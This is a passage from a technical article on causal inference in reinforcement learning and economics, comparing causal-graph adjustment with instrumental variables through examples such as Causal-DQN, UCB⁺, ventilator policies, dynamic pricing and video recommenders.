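Confounding probably explains only part of this gap. A standard DQN that played the masked games itself, and so had unconfounded data, scored only 0.13. The worst-case rule also favours actions the demonstrator often takes, which helps when the demonstrator is good. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim did not compare their method with simply copying the demonstrator, so the experiment can't separate protection against confounding from the benefit of staying close to an expert. Their detailed algorithm also mixes some random actions into the data, so the data are not purely observational.

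With a stronger demonstrator, Causal-DQN's mean score was 0.55, while the standard networks scored about 0. Causal-DQN failed at Boxing because this demonstrator fought in the half of the ring that the mask covered. When the researchers masked the other half, it reached the maximum score of 100.

The method needs no list of confounders, but it still assumes the coarse graph of a confounded MDP, with hidden factors drawn independently at each step. Pong does not fit this graph, because the opponent's paddle is close to where it was at the previous step. The proof therefore doesn't strictly cover Pong, although the algorithm played it well.

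### Letting the bounds guide experiments

Bounds are more useful when the agent can also experiment, because the agent can then compare one action's upper bound with what another action has earned. In the inventory example, an agent that tries matching the order to the stock soon finds that doing so earns about 0.82 a day. The upper bound from the records for not matching is only 0.19, so the agent has little reason to try it.

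Bareinboim and colleagues add this idea to the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which always picks the action with the highest plausible reward given its trials so far. Their version, UCB⁺, also keeps each action's highest plausible reward within the bounds from the records. They tested it in the clinic with 5,000 old records. Treatment 0 cured 40% of patients, and they varied how much worse treatment 1 was.

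| Recovery under treatment 1 | Upper bound from the records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | UCB⁺ settles on treatment 0 almost immediately |
| 30% | 50% | UCB⁺ performs the same as ordinary UCB |

In the first row, the upper bound for treatment 1 is below treatment 0's true rate. The theoretical limit on regret after 10,000 patients falls from about 247 to 1.3. In the second row, the records rule out nothing useful, but they do no harm. An agent that treated the 5,000 records as its own trials did worse than one with no records. With a gap of ten points, its estimates still favoured the wrong treatment late in the 10,000 trials.

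The same approach works for sequences of treatments. In one two-stage simulation, the upper bound for a poor policy was 0.628, below the best policy's 0.676, and the agent learned much faster. In another, the upper bound was 0.988 and the records made no difference.

UCB⁺ follows the bounds whenever they conflict with the agent's own data. This is safe only if the records describe the same kind of patients as the experiment and there are enough records to estimate the bounds accurately. If the clinic's new patients respond better to treatment 1 than its old ones did, an outdated upper bound could stop the agent from ever trying that treatment.

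Reward shaping is a more cautious way to use the bounds. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calculates an upper bound Φ(s) on the value of each state. In the standard form of shaping, the agent then receives an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from s to s′, which encourages it to explore promising states first. Over a long run, these extra rewards cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so a misleading bound can slow learning but can't change which policy is best. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the method to continuous actions, such as moving a robot's joints.

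## When is a causal graph impractical and an instrument the better choice?

An instrument is the better choice when nobody can rule out hidden confounders of the action but something close to a lottery has shifted the action. In a footnote, Li and colleagues object to graphs more broadly, saying that economists often lack the causal knowledge needed to draw them. They don't argue the point themselves but cite *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), an essay by the economist Guido Imbens that the *Journal of Economic Literature* published in 2020.

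The essay compares graphs with potential outcomes, not with instruments. Potential outcomes are a notation in which the analyst writes down what would happen to each person under each treatment. Economists use this notation for several research designs, including instruments. Most of the essay's examples concern a single treatment, such as education or a training programme, rather than a sequence of decisions.

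### Why Imbens doubts large graphs

Imbens's main objection concerns missing arrows. In a 1995 example, Pearl considered how fumigating the soil affects a crop that suffers from eelworms, a pest. The graph has seven variables, including the eelworm population at four different times and the number of birds. Ten arrows connect them, so the graph rules out a direct effect for 11 of the 21 pairs of variables.

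Imbens suggests two more arrows, one from birds to yield because birds may eat the seeds, and one from fumigation to birds because fumigation may change their food supply. The arrow from birds to yield is enough to make the effect of fumigation on yield unidentifiable. Last season's eelworms influence both the decision to fumigate and the number of birds, so this arrow opens the path fumigation ← last season's eelworms → birds → yield. The data include neither those eelworms nor the birds, so no recorded variable can block the path.

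Imbens writes that it is easy to argue that an arrow exists but hard to convince an audience that one does not. This is especially true in social science, where most effects that could exist do. He would rather look for a setting where a familiar design, such as an instrument, makes most of the arrows irrelevant.

Supply and demand are also hard to represent in a causal graph. The market price settles where the quantity sellers offer equals the quantity buyers want. Price and quantity determine each other at the same time, but a causal graph cannot contain a loop. Imbens tried to draw such a market in two ways and was satisfied with neither. One graph had a loop, and the other used whole supply and demand curves as nodes, where it is unclear how do-calculus would apply.

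Economists also rely on assumptions about the shape of an effect. In the inventory example, the arrow from the head-office memo to the order looks the same whether or not the memo ever discourages an order. The local average treatment effect, which Imbens and Joshua Angrist introduced in 1994, depends on the assumption that the memo never does, which is called monotonicity. Imbens quotes *The Book of Why* (2018), in which Pearl and Dana Mackenzie accept that instruments can uncover causal information that do-calculus cannot.

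Finally, Imbens complains that books about graphs rely on toy models, whereas economists adopt methods after seeing them work on real problems. He still thinks graphs show assumptions clearly and have had less influence in economics than they should have.

### What the defenders of graphs reply

Pearl (2020), in *On Imbens’s Comparison of Two Approaches to Empirical Economics*, answers that a graph is only the outline of a structural causal model, and that anyone who uses such a model can state monotonicity with the same formula as Imbens. This is correct, but the arrows do not show the assumption, so the analyst has to write it next to the graph.

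Pearl's stronger point is that most of the instruments economists use are valid only after adjusting for other variables, and adjusting for the wrong one can invalidate a good instrument. One of Imbens's examples uses distance to the nearest college as an instrument for the effect of education on earnings. Suppose distance is unrelated to ambition in the whole population, but the analyst adjusts for whether people applied for a college grant. Someone who applied despite living far away is probably more ambitious than someone who applied and lives nearby. Among applicants, distance is therefore related to ambition, which also raises earnings, so the instrument is no longer valid. A graph would show that the application is a collider, meaning that both distance and ambition affect it.

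Pearl largely accepts Imbens's complaint about missing applications ("There is much truth to Imbens's observation") and blames economists for rejecting graphs outright. Epidemiologists use graphs routinely, but Deng and Du found that researchers who publish them in medical journals seldom say what evidence supports the arrows, so wide use has not solved the problem Imbens describes.

Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*, show that even when an instrument's graph is correct, no formula gives the average effect of the action without a further assumption, such as linearity. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) likewise assumes that hidden factors have an additive effect on the outcome. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), which assumes a known graph, notes that instrument methods do not need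 the graph but make stronger distributional assumptions, whereas adjustment removes confounding exactly if the graph is available.

Hünermund and Bareinboim also stress that data can contradict a graph, and that a failed independence test shows which part needs correcting. But no such test can detect a hidden common cause of an action and its outcome, so the graph's most important claim, that no such cause exists, is as untestable as the exclusion restriction.

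A causal graph can represent variables that seem to determine each other simultaneously by showing how they affect each other over time. In an old model of a crop market, farmers decide how much to plant based on last year's price, and the harvest then determines this year's price. Suppose the harvest is 20 plus half of last year's price, and the price is 110 minus the harvest. If the price starts at 80, the next three harvests are 60, 45 and 52.5, and the corresponding prices are 50, 65 and 57.5. Every arrow in the graph points forward in time. A loop appears only if the analyst assumes that the market has already settled, at a price of 60 and a harvest of 50, and treats the two as simultaneous.

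### Which objections apply to sequential decisions?

Simultaneity is mainly a problem in economics rather than in reinforcement learning, which already divides time into steps. If a shop posts a price and then counts its sales, the graph needs no loop between price and sales. Simultaneity is still a problem when the records are too coarse, such as one average price a month for a market that settles every minute.

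Monotonicity also matters less, because a policy sets the action for everyone, not only for those whose actions the instrument changes. Sequential methods need other assumptions about functional form, such as that hidden factors affect the next state only additively. The arrows in a causal graph do not show these assumptions either, so this part of Imbens's argument holds.

The objection about missing arrows is the most important one for sequential decisions, but Li and colleagues state it too broadly. Evaluating a policy in the ten-variable problem requires only the 11 judgements about hidden causes, not the whole graph, and their own method still requires ten of those judgements.

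An analyst who uses a lottery as an instrument for all 11 outcomes, instead of a graph, must still defend 11 claims. The claims are then about what the lottery could affect besides the action, rather than what the decision maker knew.

Even when a lottery assigns the instrument, the instrument can affect the outcome other than through the treatment. Imbens discusses a trial in which random assignment is the instrument for taking a cholesterol drug. Side effects could lead some patients to stop taking the drug and seek another treatment, and assignment would then affect cholesterol through that treatment too. Imbens concludes that missing arrows are rarely credible at first sight, and this includes the ones an instrument requires.

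### Comparing the two

| | Adjustment with a graph | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge needed | What the decision maker reacted to, and which variables are safe to adjust for | Why the instrument affects outcomes only through the action, and an assumption about shape |
| Data needed | The important common causes, and each action tried in similar situations | The instrument, and enough change in the action |
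| What it estimates | Effects in all situations that the records cover | Effects for the cases that the instrument moves, unless a shape assumption extends them |
| Result of a small error | A weak hidden confounder causes a small bias | A weak instrument magnifies any direct effect it has on the outcome |
| Long horizons | The history to adjust for grows at every step unless the process is Markov | The instrument must be valid at every step, and few cases may respond every time |

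An instrument's estimate is usually less precise than a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients. Suppose half of all patients receive a treatment, about half recover, and a lottery raises the chance of treatment by 20 percentage points. The instrument's estimate then has about five times the standard error of the simple comparison, so it needs 25 times as many records for the same precision. But more records do not reduce the bias that hidden confounders cause in the simple comparison. The table shows when a valid instrument has the lower average squared error.

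| Bias in the simple comparison | Records beyond which the instrument is more accurate |
|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 60,000 |
| 5 percentage points | 9,600 |
| 10 percentage points | 2,400 |

This holds only if the instrument is very close to valid. If the lottery directly changed recovery by one percentage point, dividing by 0.2 would turn that into a bias of five points.

When the agent runs its own experiments, a graph can also improve precision in a way that an instrument does not. Gazi and colleagues describe causal knowledge as a way to trade variance for bias, because the agent has less to learn from scratch but any mistake in the graph affects what it learns. This trade is attractive when each person provides little data, as in HeartSteps.

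### Hospital records with many covariates

Suppose a hospital wants a policy for when to take patients off a ventilator. Every morning, staff record 40 measurements for each patient, and a doctor decides whether the patient is ready to breathe alone. By the counting rule for the ten-variable problem, a complete graph would require 2,542 judgements. Evaluating a policy requires only 41 of them if hidden causes last no more than a day. All 41 depend on whether doctors react to anything missing from the record that also affects the patient's progress.

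Doctors can help answer that question. If they decide mainly from the charts, adjustment is feasible with a grouped graph that has one node for all 40 measurements. It would be safer to also ask them which measurements might be colliders, since a grouped graph doesn't show which ones are.

The larger risk may be that the records contain too little variation in how similar patients were treated. With 40 yes-or-no measurements, a patient could be in any of about a trillion states, and doctors may treat patients in the same state almost identically. Imbens notes that discussions of graphs leave this problem out.

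A simulation in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* shows that a good fit to the recorded data does not rule out this problem. The data came from a near-optimal policy for investing capital and covered only 11 of the 4,795 possible state-action pairs. One algorithm's error on the recorded data was about 1,500 times smaller than another's. Yet their estimates of the actions' values were about equally wrong across all the pairs, and each picked the best action in only 6% to 8% of states.

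The hospital can reduce this risk by considering only policies close to what its doctors already do, or by choosing the policy with the highest lower bound on its value. Ge and colleagues note that algorithms of this kind can find an optimal policy even when the data cover only the situations that policy leads to. These precautions address gaps in the data but do not address hidden confounding.

If doctors rely heavily on how a patient looks at the bedside, adjustment fails and the hospital should look for an instrument. The duty rota is a poor one. Some doctors remove ventilators earlier than others, but the same doctor also chooses the patient's sedation and fluids, so the rota changes several treatments at once. A better instrument would be a software reminder, shown each morning for a random half of patients, to consider removing the ventilator. The hospital would still have to check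 that the reminder does not change other care.

A graph and an experiment can also work together. Suppose the choice of ward affects recovery only by changing when the ventilator comes off. Families' wishes influence both the ward and the timing, and an unrecorded sign of severity influences both the ward and recovery. Ordinary records cannot identify the effect of early removal:

- If the analyst ignores the ward, severity confounds the comparison through the path timing ← ward ← severity → recovery.
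- If the analyst adjusts for the ward, it acts as a collider and links families' wishes to severity.

Now suppose the hospital assigns wards by lottery for a month. Neither wishes nor severity can influence the ward, so a plain comparison of early and late removal in that month's records gives the average effect for everyone. Hünermund and Bareinboim call the general approach identification by surrogate experiments. It uses a lottery, as an instrument does, but needs no assumption about shape. However, the graph must be right that no hidden factor affects both timing and recovery directly. If one does, the ward is an ordinary instrument, and the analyst needs the assumption about shape.

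### Dynamic pricing with random price changes

A shop that adds a random amount to its prices creates its own instrument. Li and colleagues cite a 2019 study of this kind by Nambiar and colleagues, which used randomised experiments to construct instruments and find the best prices even though the seller's model of demand was wrong. The study's state variables were independent over time, so it did not cover prices that change future demand.

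Suppose a shop sells 100 bags of coffee a week at $10 each, and each bag costs the shop $4. The shop now raises or lowers the price by $1 at random each week. A $1 cut increases that week's sales by 30 bags but reduces the next week's by 20, because customers have stocked up.

| | Bags sold per week | Weekly profit |
|---|---|---|
| Usual price of $10 | 100 | $600 |
| $9, judged by one week | 130 | $650 |
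| $9, kept permanently | 110 | $550 |

An agent that looked only at the current week would choose $9 and lose $50 a week. The random price is a valid instrument for that week's sales, but the state is missing last week's price. Drawing an arrow from last week's price to this week's sales makes the omission clear. Because the shop draws a new random change each week, it can estimate the effects of both prices from the same records. The shop can use this small graph and the random changes together without listing the reasons customers buy coffee.

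The shop may not need an instrument method if it logs the price it had planned to charge before the random change. It can then adjust for the planned price, so that only the random part varies. This gives the same answer as an instrument when effects are linear. An instrument is more useful if customers pay something other than the posted price, for example because staff give discounts to people who hesitate. Unrecorded hesitation then affects both the price paid and the sale, but not the random change.

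With these numbers, random price changes of $1 lower the average profit by $30 a week, and changes of $2 lower it by $120. But the larger changes reach the same precision in a quarter of the time, so the total cost is the same. Larger changes are more likely to annoy customers, and demand may not follow a straight line over a wider range of prices.

The instrument would fail if every price cut came with a "sale" badge that attracted buyers by itself. Even a perfect estimate from the experiment would overstate the benefit of a permanent price cut if rivals ignored a one-week cut but matched a permanent one. Without random price changes, the shop would need an outside influence on its prices, like the airline's fuel costs, or a record of everything its managers considered when they set them.

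### A recommender whose logs omit what users saw

Suppose a video app logs the list it sends to each user and the user's clicks, but not how far the user scrolls. Video A is always at the top of the list and video B is always fifth:

| | Users who see it | Clicks among those who see it | Clicks in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A, top slot | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Video B, fifth slot | 30% | 20% | 6% |

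The log makes A look better, although users who see B are twice as likely to click on it.

Randomising the slots would not let a standard instrument method estimate the effect of seeing a video, because the log does not record which users saw it. The method divides the change in clicks by the change in the share of users who saw the video. Adjustment also needs a record of who saw the video, so it fails too.

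The app can still learn to make better lists if its developers treat the slot as the action. They control the slot, so they can log everything that influences it. If they put B at the top for a random group of users, 18% of that group will click on it, compared with 9% for A. These click rates and the simple graph slot → seen → click are enough to rank the videos, even if the developers never learn what anyone saw.

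In the same experiment, clicks on B triple when it moves from the fifth slot to the top, which suggests that three times as many users see the top slot as the fifth. The developers could use this ratio to correct old logs for other videos, but they would have to assume that nobody clicks on a video without seeing it and that users who scroll down like the videos as much as those who do not.

The missing information also matters over many visits, because a user who saw B yesterday may be tired of it today, while a user who never scrolled that far is not. The state should therefore include the slots from earlier visits. Similarly, the HeartSteps state includes earlier suggestions because the app does not measure people's reactions.

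Some logs contain only clicks. In such a log, a video that ten out of 20 users clicked on looks the same as one that ten out of 1,000 clicked on. Hünermund and Bareinboim explain that when the outcome determines which cases enter the data, researchers cannot recover the effect without stronger assumptions about the functions that relate the variables. A random slot does not help either, because the log omits the users who did not click. The developers have to change the logging before they choose a method.

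If they start recording what appears on the screen, they can also reuse experiments from one device on another. Hünermund and Bareinboim discuss a similar case in advertising, where a company has run experiments on computers and wants to predict results on phones. In the notation of the video app, the formula is

P(click on phones | do(slot)) = Σ over seen of P(click on computers | do(slot), seen) × P(seen on phones | slot)

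Suppose 20% of computer users who see B click on it, and half of phone users see the fifth slot. The formula predicts that 10% of phone users will click on B in that slot. The prediction holds only if the two groups differ only in how much they see and no hidden factor affects both scrolling and clicking. Keen users probably scroll further and click more often, so a small experiment on phones would be a better basis for the decision if the company can run one.
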